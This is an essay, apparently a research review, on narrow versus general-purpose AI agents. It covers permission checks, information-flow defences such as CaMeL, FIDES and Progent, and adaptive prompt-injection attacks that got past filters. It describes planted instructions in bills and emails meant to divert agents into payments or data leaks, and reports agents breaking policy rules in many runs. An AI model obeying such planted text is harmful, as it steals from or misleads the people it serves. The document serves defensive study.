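The zeros are less impressive than they look. The checks that counted violations are the ones that blocked them, so the result had to be zero, and the count leaves out every requirement that code can't enforce. The violations without checks tell us more. These models had the rules in front of them and still broke at least one in a fifth to a half of ordinary runs. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 helped a lot with the airline tasks, but it left one run in five breaking a rule that a few lines of code would have enforced. (The researchers couldn't classify another 10% of the GPT-5 airline runs.)

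The medical agent also provides a small test of narrower tools. It originally had two very general tools for sending requests to the records system. Replacing them with eight specific tools reduced the share of runs with violations from 39% to 23% before the researchers added any checks. Against hostile users, the share fell from 78% to 62%. The agent completed 59% of ordinary tasks with the specific tools, down from 64%, but it completed 67% once the researchers added the checks.

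The checks didn't reduce the number of completed tasks, which is a little surprising. With only 50 tasks, the airline gains could easily be due to chance, but the gain for the car assistant was statistically significant, as was the gain for the medical assistant over the same tools without checks. Hong and colleagues looked through the records of the runs for an explanation. When a check blocks an action, the agent gets a refusal and a reason and can try something else, where it might otherwise have done the wrong thing and stopped. The robot can similarly move its cut back to the family's side of the fence.

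These results are for agents with narrow jobs and may depend on that. The researchers also reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found only five with checkable rules that applied to everything the agent did. All five were for agents with a limited range of tasks. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules, although one had checkable rules for individual tasks. An airline can list what its booking agent must never do because the agent has only a few tools. The case for narrow permissions therefore has something in common with the case for specialised systems, because even a general model needs a job limited enough for someone to write the rules.

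### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

The worst opponent in these tests was a difficult user. But the robot also reads text from strangers, and its four rules treat an order the same way whether the idea for it came from the owner or from a web page.

One response is to restrict which powers an agent can hold at the same time. Willison warns against the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instructions to collect private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. A way to send information out can be hard to spot. For example, an agent that can load a picture from any web address can leak data by putting it in the address.

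Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule and extends it from stolen data to harmful actions. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it changes things or communicates with the outside world

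If a job needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. An agent can also change its combination partway through a session. For example, a household assistant could look up plants on the open web, then permanently shut off its outside communication before opening the family's papers.

The gardening robot has to take in untrusted text, because it reads labels and notes, and it has to act, because it cuts things and places orders. It should therefore have no access to private data or accounts, including the family's email and bank login. The payments agent needs that access and also has to act, so it should take input only from sources the family trusts. But its job is to read bills, and anyone can forge a bill. If the family can't keep forged bills out, the agent combines untrusted input, private access and the ability to act, and a parent should approve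 its payments. A single machine that did both jobs would combine all three even without forged bills, because it would still read labels and notes in the garden.

The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for the degree to which a system has each property. A robot that can spend £30 at one shop and an agent that can move £50,000 both have property C. Human approval can also fail, as in Meta's example of a user who blindly confirms a warning. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

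### Tracking where data came from

The Rule of Two classifies an agent that reads bills as either having untrustworthy input or not. A finer method tracks each piece of data separately, so the agent can read a stranger's text without that text determining its actions.

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) does this with two models and an interpreter. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, explains the design. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps to take. A second model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. The interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and who may read it. It uses these tags to enforce the policy before each tool call, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes.

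Suppose the owner tells a CaMeL-style payments agent to pay the latest gas bill. The planning model writes a plan to find the bill, extract the amount and account number, and pay. The second model reads the bill. If someone has hidden an instruction in the bill to pay an extra £900, the agent won't make that payment, because the plan has no step for it and the second model can't add one. An attacker can still change the account number on the bill. But the number carries a tag showing that it came from an email, and the policy can require account numbers to come from the family's saved list of payees.

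This resembles Hardy's ticket, which let a program act on a file only if the user had given it the right to do so. It is also more precise than blocking whole channels. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email at all, planted text can get it to send private data in a plausible-looking message. Checking where the contents came from can stop that message and still let ordinary ones through.

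Researchers have tested several of these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated bank accounts, inboxes, travel bookings and Slack workspaces. The agent works on an ordinary task, using data that contains planted text meant to divert it. Narisetty and colleagues report that, in its published results, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack of the kind it covers succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as much model input and output as the undefended agent.

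*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related system built at Microsoft. FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of data, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Combined data carries the restrictions of all its sources. If the parents and the accountant may read one document, and the parents and the gardener may read another, only the parents may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

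FIDES can then let an agent take an important action only if untrusted data didn't influence the choice of action, and send information only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

The first rule severely limits an ordinary agent. Once the robot's model has read one plant label, the label may influence everything it produces afterwards, so the rule no longer lets it order seeds. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. A separate model without tools can answer questions about the contents. If the question is whether sweet peas are in stock, the program can restrict the answer to yes or no. Whoever wrote the shop's page can still make the answer false, but can't use it to pass on an instruction, such as to order a garden gnome.

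Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals. The tested version didn't restrict answers to yes or no, because they found most tasks didn't need that restriction. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks on, no attacks succeeded against either. The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. The next table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

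| Simulated setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On a simple average of the four settings, checks cut the ordinary agent's score from about 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered only 8 points of the loss. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES beat the ordinary agent by 16 points, and its score on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

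The banking result matters most to the family. In many of those tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. Once the agent reads the file, the program treats its later choices as untrusted and blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues count most such failures as the system working as intended, which is correct under the system's own rules. But following instructions in a document is a large part of paying bills, and an agent can't do that without letting the document influence its actions.

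The result of zero successful attacks also depends on how the researchers labeled the data. They marked as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack used, which gave the system advance information about where attacks could come from. A family would have to label its data correctly without seeing the attacks first.

Agents completed many fewer tasks with FIDES but no fewer with Hong and colleagues' checks, though the two tests posed different problems. The airline agent had to obey fixed rules while helping the person talking to it, whereas the banking agent often had to take directions from a file that a stranger could have altered. The airline result is probably the better guide for a gardening robot with a few simple jobs.

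### Permissions for one task at a time

A household that still wants one machine to plant bulbs and pay the gas bill could give it different permissions for each task. The machine could use the shop but not the bank while planting, and the bank but not the shed while paying the bill. Shi and colleagues designed Progent to set permissions this way.

When the user makes a request, a language model drafts a policy for that task alone, before it reads any outside material. The policy is a set of rules about tools and their arguments. For each tool call, the program applies the prohibitions first, then the permissions, and refuses any call that no rule allows.

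An agent sometimes discovers that it needs more access, and an attacker would try to exploit this. In one example, a user asks the agent to do the tasks in Alice's email. The initial policy lets the agent search for that email and do nothing else. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to Slack, so the agent needs to read mail and use Slack. But one of those messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. The legitimate request for more access and the malicious one both come from text that the agent has read.

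Progent handles this by comparing the old policy with the proposed one. Write *A*(*P*) for the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. The program applies a new policy *P′* automatically only if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused. A logic solver makes this comparison, so a persuasive email can't affect the answer. Lowering the robot's monthly limit from £30 to £20 would go through automatically, but adding a second shop would need approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only stay the same or shrink.

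Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB, while task completion stayed about the same. These figures come from tests in which every request for more access was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. When a security-minded person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none did. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a careful reviewer wouldn't have had to look at many.

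The remaining failures on ASB mostly involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, so the language model drafting the policy allowed them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes more generally that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. The solver can prove that a new policy is no more permissive than the previous one, but it can't check whether the previous one was sensible.

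### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests used attacks that researchers had written before the defence existed, whereas a real attacker can look at what failed and try something else. Narisetty and colleagues recount what happened to twelve earlier defences, which tried to detect malicious text or train models to ignore it. Researchers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. When Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence, they got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

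Enforcement from outside the model should be harder to defeat, because clever wording has no effect on a program that only compares a price with a limit. An attacker has to find a harmful action that the policy allows, or get someone to widen the policy. But this is an argument about design, and for some time little testing supported it.

Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on Progent, including planted text that told the model maintaining the policy to allow more tools. They again approved every policy change automatically, and the attacks raised the attack success rate only marginally. Narisetty and colleagues ran a separate test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over three runs, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written specifically for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, so knowing the defence gave the attacker no advantage. They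 call this one small data point because it involved a weak model and a single attack template.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, June 2026) is a larger comparison, covering ten defences and five models on tasks that included banking, travel and shopping. The attacker was a language model that repeatedly rewrote the planted text. It had no access to the agent's internals and no information about which defence was running, but it did get feedback on which attempts had worked. Anyone who can post text where an agent will read it, and can afford to rent a good model, could do much the same.

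Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the adapting attacker made progress against all of them except Progent. One of the five, a filter called PIGuard, had blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. The researchers found that most of the ten defences were either insecure or made the agent considerably less useful, although some that restrict the agent's actions from outside gave real protection.

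The wording of the user's request also made a large difference. Ma and colleagues compared tasks in which the user specifies the action and its details, tasks in which the user specifies the action but the agent must read the details from a document, and tasks in which the user tells the agent to do whatever the document says. Attacks succeeded much more often on the last kind. A planted note has little influence on a request like "Give bed three 40 litres", but it becomes the source of the task when the user says "follow the instructions on the shed". A policy then can't block the attacker's action as unnecessary, because the user hasn't said which actions are necessary.

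### Harm within the rules

The robot's policy still lets through the garden gnome from the seed shop's web page, because buying it breaks none of the four rules.

Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't prevent such attacks. They left two attacks out of their AgentDojo tests because these steered the agent from one legitimate hotel to another. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could change it, and that even a person couldn't tell. That is a fair reason to exclude the attacks from a test of permissions, but a family sent to the wrong hotel by one of them still loses its money.

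A robot can do a fair amount of damage while obeying its four rules. It could cut every rose to the ground without crossing the boundary, pour 200 litres a day on a bed of seedlings, or waste £30 a month. It could also say in the delivery instructions of a seed order that the family is away until the 14th, because rule 3 covers only the shop and the price.

Tracking the data would help with the delivery instructions, since a label could show that the shop isn't allowed to read the family's calendar. But it wouldn't stop every leak. Costa and colleagues note that someone who can see which tools an agent uses may be able to work out part of what it knows. If the robot stops ordering bird seed whenever the family goes on holiday, the shop can guess when the house is empty.

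Checks on tool calls also don't cover what an agent tells people. Planted text could lead the robot to report that the valve is shut when it is open, or that the roses need an expensive feed, which the owner then buys personally. In FIDES, the separate model that reads a stranger's email can still produce a false or empty summary, even though the email can't make the agent send the summary to anyone new.

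The owner could narrow rule 3 to allow only seeds. That would rule out the gnome, but the robot could still spend £30 on seeds that won't grow in clay, or on a sixth packet of sweet peas. Someone could add a rule after each such purchase. A model that understood gardening and knew what was already in the shed might not make either purchase.

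## The case for general-purpose systems

Defenders of general-purpose systems think narrow ones constantly miss problems that take wider knowledge to notice. For example, a system can tell that a sixth packet of sweet peas is a waste only if it knows what sweet peas need, what the soil is like and what is already in the shed. Defenders also argue that a model does each task better if it has learned from many, that a lot of jobs don't divide neatly into tasks for separate systems, and that a system that knows nothing outside its task can't tell when the task has become dangerous.

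These arguments don't all count against the same limits. Someone persuaded by the first could still favour narrow permissions.

### Learning from unrelated tasks

Someone who has pruned apple trees will prune pears better because the tasks are similar. Stein's paradox, named after the statistician Charles Stein, is more surprising because it shows that pooling measurements can reduce error even when the things being measured are unrelated. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who want specialised systems, admit that this is a very compelling argument for general ones.

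Suppose a household wants to estimate ten unrelated numbers, such as the acidity of bed three, next month's gas bill and the weight of the cat. It has a rough guess and one noisy measurement for each. Let *θᵢ* be the true value minus the guess, and *Xᵢ* the measurement minus the guess, in units that give the noise a variance of 1. The obvious estimate of *θᵢ* is *Xᵢ*, which has an expected squared error of 1, so the total for all ten is 10.

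The James–Stein estimate instead multiplies all ten measurements by the same factor:

estimate of *θᵢ* = (1 − 8/*S*) × *Xᵢ*, where *S* = *X*₁² + *X*₂² + … + *X*₁₀²

The 8 is the number of quantities minus 2. Noise adds 10 to *S* on average, so the measurements, taken together, tend to be further from the guesses than the true values are. The formula corrects for some of this by pulling every measurement back towards the guesses. If *S* is very large, the guesses were poor and the formula changes almost nothing.

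The total expected squared error is now 10 − 64 × E[1/*S*], where E is the average over many repetitions. When all ten true distances are zero, E[1/*S*] is exactly 1/8, and the total is 10 − 8 = 2. Since 1/*S* is always positive, the total is below 10 whatever the true values are. A similar formula works for three or more quantities.

| True distances from the guesses | Total error, separate estimates | Total error, James–Stein | James–Stein error on the tenth quantity alone |
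|---|---|---|---|
| All ten are 0 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Nine are 0, the tenth is 4 | 10 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| All ten are 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.99 |

The middle row shows that if the tenth quantity is the gas bill, pooling lowers the total error but nearly triples the error on the bill, from 1 to 2.9. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' wording could suggest a gain on every subset of the data, but the guarantee covers only the total. A family that cared more about the bill than about the other nine numbers would do better to estimate the bill separately.

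El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two replies to this argument. The first is that it is based on data alone and leaves out computation. A learner that uses all the data may need far more computation than several small learners. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also point out that scientists have organised themselves into specialised communities.

Their second reply, which they consider more important, is that the theorem assumes the data are safe to learn from. Pooling data makes it easier to identify people by cross-referencing their records, and it lets someone who tampers with one part affect the results for the rest. Tampering does limited harm in the James–Stein formula, because a single fake reading can do little more than cancel the gain for the other nine. Nobody has shown that the harm is similarly limited in a large neural network trained on both seed catalogues and bank letters.

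### Robots that learn many tasks

The theorem isn't about neural networks, so only experiments can show how much a robot gains from learning many tasks. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at the Toyota Research Institute, compared robot controllers that had learned many tasks with ones that had learned a single task, using blind, randomised trials in simulation and on real robots. Controllers that first learned many tasks were more successful and more robust, and they could learn complicated new tasks from a fraction of the data.

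*HandsOn* (2026) is a set of 50 simulated tasks for robot hands. On the 11 tasks that allowed a matched comparison, controllers trained for a single task succeeded in 9.9% of attempts, while a multi-task model called π0.5 succeeded in 29.1%. Learning more tasks may not explain all of this difference, because the two kinds of controller also differ in other ways.

The same results are also rather discouraging for general-purpose robots. Over all 50 tasks, the best of eight multi-task models succeeded 29.1% of the time. Picking the best model for each task would have raised the figure only to 35.4%. The models did best when they had to grasp something, move it and let go. On tasks that required tools, precise fitting or movements within the hand, they did 20 to 25 points worse, even after the researchers adjusted for the number and length of the human demonstrations.

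Real robots have similar trouble. *RoboArena* (2025) compared general robot models on a wide range of real tasks and found that they coped well with different viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds but struggled with precise alignment, multi-step reasoning and telling objects apart by type or colour. However, *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists camera position among the ordinary variations that still cause problems, along with table height and the phrasing of an instruction. It also warns that evaluations can miss critical failures and so overstate how ready a robot is.

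Learning many tasks seems to produce a better learned controller, but none of these comparisons includes a machine built for one job, such as an ordinary robotic mower, for which failing seven times in ten would be unacceptable.

### General and medical models

Many of the recent comparisons on language tasks come from medicine. Some test a general model against a version of it with extra medical training, and others test whole products that doctors use.

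Extra medical training does not always improve a model's performance on medical tasks. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with UltraMedical, a related model with extra medical training. On two tests of medical jargon, UltraMedical scored lower and was more overconfident about specialist terms. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) tested models on new photographs of wounds. ChatGPT scored 72.50% and Claude 62.08%, both higher than the medical models. Neither version of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, beat the non-medical Gemma 3.

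A hospital can conclude that a new general model will often beat an old medical one, but not that specialised training is ineffective. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark built on real clinical text, also found that most medical models trailed their general counterparts, but it attributes this partly to their makers starting from outdated base models. The makers had also trained them mainly on journal articles instead of patient records. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reached a similar result but cautions that the systems it compared also differed in age, training and overall capability.

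Other results favour the specialists, especially on narrow tasks:

- MedGemma's developers report in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* that it beat much larger general models on some medical image tasks. Its 4-billion-parameter version cost 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison.
- In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%, and beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders. On management plans, though, it scored 81.7%, while the best general models reached about 96%.
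- *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* tested models on sorting patients' requests. A model with only 0.1 billion parameters, trained on the hospital's own data, beat a general model with 7 billion and a medical one. The researchers call the comparison asymmetric because the larger models had no training on that data.

The asymmetry matters for a general claim about specialisation, but it matters less for the hospital, which has the data and can train the small model. It would also matter less for a family with a thousand photographs of its own roses.

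Comparisons of whole products have been more contentious. OpenEvidence, an AI tool trained on medical literature, is used by 40% of US physicians, by the company's estimate. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, published in June 2026, in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed both OpenEvidence and a rival clinical tool, UpToDate Expert AI. A panel of AI models graded the answers to 500 benchmark questions, and physicians graded the answers to 100 questions based on real questions from physicians.

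OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It claimed that the general models' training data had included the benchmark questions, and that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann stands by the results and says the team made the required disclosures. Two outside experts told Spichak that the comparison on physicians' questions was the most convincing part, although one of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi, thought the general models might have benefited from being more fluent.

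A second study reached the opposite result. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 real questions in their own specialties, without telling them which systems wrote the answers. Each system's score was its win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

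| System | Win difference, accuracy | Win difference, clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

The specialised product clearly won, but OpenEvidence was heavily involved in the study. The questions came from its own users, and it ran the survey, emailing 12,000 physicians to recruit the 149. On questions from an outside benchmark, its lead on accuracy shrank to 14.1. Answer length also affected the results, because physicians tended to favour the longer of two answers when judging accuracy, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons. However, Feng and colleagues fixed their analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which.

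They attribute their results to careful engineering for a particular group of users, and don't conclude that general models can't do the work. A company could presumably do the same engineering for a product built on a general model. Adam Rodman, a physician who uses both kinds of system, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general model. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

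### Small models for routine steps

A large general model may not be worth its extra cost, even if it does every step of a job better than a small one. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues that small models should handle most of an agent's steps. The paper counts a model as small if it runs at a useful speed on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 mostly meant fewer than 10 billion parameters.

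"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" argues that an agent uses only a small part of what its model can do. A developer may write pages of instructions to make a general-purpose model format its calls to five tools correctly. The paper argues that a small model trained on those calls should be enough, and that it may be more reliable because it has learned only one format. It estimates that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion parameters.

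A developer could make the switch gradually:

1. Start with a large model and record its calls.
2. Remove private data from the records and group similar calls together.
3. Train a small model on each group, for which 10,000 to 100,000 examples should usually be enough.
4. Send those calls to the small models and repeat as new records come in.

Belcak and colleagues estimate that small models could take over about 60% of the calls in MetaGPT (an open-source agent that imitates a software company), 40% in Open Operator (a workflow agent) and 70% in Cradle (an agent that operates a computer through its screen). They judged this from what each agent does and didn't test the replacements. If all calls originally cost the same and small models took over 60% of them at a twentieth of the price, the bill would fall to 0.4 + 0.6/20 = 43% of what it was. It couldn't fall below 40% however cheap the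 small models became, because the large model would still handle the other 40% of calls.

Critics can object that larger models of the same generation understand language better, even on narrow tasks. Belcak and colleagues reply that extra training and more computation at the time of use can close the gap, and that agents break problems into pieces so simple that deep understanding adds little. They concede that large shared data centres might be cheaper, because a provider can keep a general model in use all day, while a specialised one sits idle between jobs. They work for Nvidia and recommend several of its models and tools, which is a reason to want independent tests of the 40 to 70% figure, though the basic point about cost is hard to dispute.

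All of this is possible in a general-purpose product, as long as its job can be divided into simple pieces. A household assistant that accepts any request, for example, could run on a dozen small models without the family noticing.

### Jobs that don't split cleanly

Suppose the family's water bill doubles. The payments agent pays it because it comes from the right company. The robot finds bed three soggy and waters it less. An agent that knew about both the bill and the soggy bed could work out that the valve is leaking.

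The makers could fix this by having the robot send its monthly water use to the payments agent, which would compare it with the bill. But that only works for leaks, and the next problem might depend on a link between the garden and the finances that nobody has thought of.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) uses his own writing as an example to object to Drexler's picture of many bounded services. While writing the piece, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it constantly, and he couldn't see how one service would hold that impression while another did the writing. He allows that an intelligent system might have parts, but argues that people will do badly if they insist on designing the parts, or even on understanding them, because systems that learn their own internal structure already outperform systems whose structure people designed.

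He also expects many services to need the same abilities. People use much the same abilities for nearly everything they do, so it would probably be more efficient to build them once and share them across services. A system that could learn new tasks quickly, as people do, would also avoid the need to retrain a service for each task.

If the services do stay separate, an overseer has to choose and combine them for each new job. Ngo thinks it would need to understand the world broadly and follow long-term plans. In that case, a household that bought ten narrow machines and a coordinator would have bought a general agent. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, and that the two of them mainly disagree about how well such a system could compete.

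Ngo's argument is mostly about which systems will outcompete the others, and he partly agrees with Drexler on safety. He thinks superintelligence made of services would be much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a single agent with open-ended goals, but he doesn't expect people to stop at services.

Economists make a version of this argument about firms. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite research that found a company has a strong incentive to take over its supplier when the two struggle to specify the terms of a contract. A leaking valve is the kind of thing such a contract would leave out. They also grant that customers can get more value from products that work together, which is why software companies sell all-in-one suites. They object that integration gives a few companies too much power over everyone else, and that what is good for the integrated system may be bad for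 those who depend on it. This is a good argument to make to a competition regulator, but a family with a £400 water bill may still want the integrated product.

### The pressure to let agents act

A family could try to get most of the benefit at less risk by letting a general system see everything but only report what it finds. It would report that the valve seems to be leaking, and a parent would turn off the water. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this kind of arrangement won't last. He uses "tool AI" for a system that gives people information and leaves the actions to them, and "agent AI" for one that acts itself.

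One of Gwern's reasons is speed. If a person's review takes up half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast AI can make the whole process only twice as fast. As the AI gets faster, the review takes up a larger share of the total time. Reviewers may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program, Gwern writes that from about 2007 victories increasingly came from exploiting the human partner's mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. Similarly, a parent who approves forty payments a month and has never found a bad one probably doesn't check the later ones very carefully.

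He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to collect, which parts of its input to study and how long to think about a question can learn more from less. And an agent can always do a tool's job by taking no action except to answer, so in principle the best agent is at least as good as the best tool.

This argument supports autonomy but has little bearing on generality. The pressure to remove human review applies fully to a program that only trades. Extending the argument to breadth, on the grounds that a general model can do a narrow model's job by ignoring everything else it has learned, assumes that breadth has no drawbacks. The small triage model suggests that it has some. Gwern also acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents. The permissions on a bank account are partly a restraint of this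 kind, because a bank that has to refund stolen money has its own reasons to insist on a limit.

### Knowing when a task is dangerous

Suppose the owner asks the robot to clear the bed beside the sandpit and plant something tall and purple. Monkshood fits that description and grows well in a damp border, but it is extremely poisonous. A good gardening manual would list it as poisonous, but might leave out that a sandpit suggests a young child plays there, or that young children put leaves in their mouths.

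The robot could plant the monkshood without breaking any of its four rules. A robot that had learned nothing about children, allergies or poisons would be no safer, because it could still plant the monkshood and would be less able to recognize why it shouldn't.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on its robot models, uses the term "semantic safety" for this problem. In the report, the term covers the "innumerable" commonsense constraints on working around people, most of which come up rarely. A maker can and should give a narrow robot a list of poisonous plants and a sensor that detects people, but the list won't include the wasps' nest next to the swing or the slug pellets that the owner has left in a cereal bowl.

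*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) recalls that when someone asked roboticists in 2009 about Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, they objected that the laws were in English and that nobody knew how to program that. A model trained on general text can take English rules as input, so the paper presents a method for generating "constitutions", or sets of written rules for robots, and automatically amending them to fit human judgements better. These rules guide the model but, unlike permissions, do not enforce limits on what it can do.

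Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a model that identifies the risk of electric shock in a video of a child near an electrical outlet and calculates the last moment at which someone could step in, 3.5 seconds into the clip. A robot trained only to vacuum would have no basis for distinguishing the outlet from the rest of the wall.

Some evidence also suggests that this understanding comes from general training. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model, with a robotics model that had extra training on safety questions. The two did about equally well on questions about dangerous scenes and on scenarios based on real injury reports, which suggests that the extra training added little, at least on that test.

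Even people who prefer small models seem to accept part of this argument. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models as the default for agents and larger ones only for a few hard cases, including safety-critical judgements that need "nuanced understanding".

The argument works against limits on knowledge, but much less against other limits. Drexler's bounded services could know all about children, and so could a robot with three buttons and a spending cap of thirty pounds. Both the knowledge and the cap would make the robot safer. The payments agent needs less of this kind of knowledge, though knowing what a forged bill looks like would help it.

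Google DeepMind also supplements judgement with other safeguards. It combines semantic safety with physical and operational measures, and compares these safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Its models are designed to stop work when a person enters the robot's area, but Google DeepMind describes this as ongoing research, not a guaranteed, safety-rated feature. A robot with blades should have a stop mechanism that works even if the model fails to recognise a person.

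The published tests also don't show whether a model that recognises a danger would act on it. The injury scenarios were posed as questions, and the model had been set to look for hazards in the video of the child. A robot trimming a hedge would have to notice a child while following instructions about the hedge.

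## Does safe behaviour carry over from one task to another?

A family might watch its gardening robot for a summer before trusting it. The robot prunes, mows and waters, and it stops its blades whenever a child runs past. In September someone asks it to spray the apple tree for scab, which it has never done. A general-purpose robot can probably work out how to spray a tree, but it is less clear whether it will also wait for the wind to drop and keep the spray off the sandpit.

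If safe behaviour carries over to new tasks as well as skill does, testing an agent on some tasks gives people a reason to trust it with others, and a general-purpose system needs far less testing than its breadth suggests. If only skill carries over, the family gets a robot that sprays competently but unsafely, which is more dangerous than a robot that can't spray at all.

### What tests on known tasks can show

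If a robot has an accident in a fraction *p* of its jobs, the chance that it gets through *n* independent jobs without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if the robot prunes 300 bushes without an accident, the family can be fairly confident that its accident rate for pruning is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need to see it prune about 3,000 bushes without an accident.

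This assumes that the tests resemble later use. If the system is tested by pruning three hundred bushes in July, the family learns little about how it will behave on a frosty morning in January, and nothing about how it will handle spraying.

A maker could test a sample of jobs instead. Suppose it had a complete list of the jobs that customers will request, drew 30 at random, and found the robot safe at every one. By the same arithmetic, the robot is probably unsafe at no more than about 10% of the jobs on the list. A robot with three buttons doesn't need sampling, because its maker can test all three jobs thoroughly. But nobody has a complete list for a robot with a microphone, and a maker who chooses 30 jobs will choose ones it has already thought of. Trusting the robot with other jobs requires some reason to think that safe behaviour carries over to them.

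### Learning from safe and unsafe teachers

Several earlier studies found agents that could do new tasks, but not safely. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) asked whether better training would fix this or whether safety is inherently harder to transfer.

In their experiments, a "student" learns to copy a teacher's actions on one set of tasks and then faces tasks it hasn't seen. One kind of teacher acts safely, while another does the same tasks and ignores safety. The researchers measured how far the student's actions departed from its own teacher's, rather than its success at the tasks, because safety rules change how much success is possible. For example, a drone that has to fly around an obstacle takes longer to arrive.

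Safe behaviour can be divided into two parts. Risk avoidance means staying out of situations known to be dangerous, and risk handling means coping when something goes wrong anyway.

One experiment used a simulated quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. The student learned to fly to 30 target positions, and the researchers tested it on 10 others. One safe teacher steered around 25 forbidden cubes. Another had learned to stay on course while an opponent pushed the drone with a force of up to a fifth of its weight. The researchers kept only the runs in which students learned their training examples almost perfectly.

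In the other experiment, the student was a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, which learned to create and update customer records in a web program. It trained on 24 kinds of task and was then tested on six new ones. The teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without seven safety rules in its instructions. The rules required the agent to warn the user before saving personal data, entering a phone number that didn't have exactly ten digits, or entering a plainly fake email address. The researchers planted many such errors in the data.

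| Agent | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Safe (risk avoidance) | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (risk handling) | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
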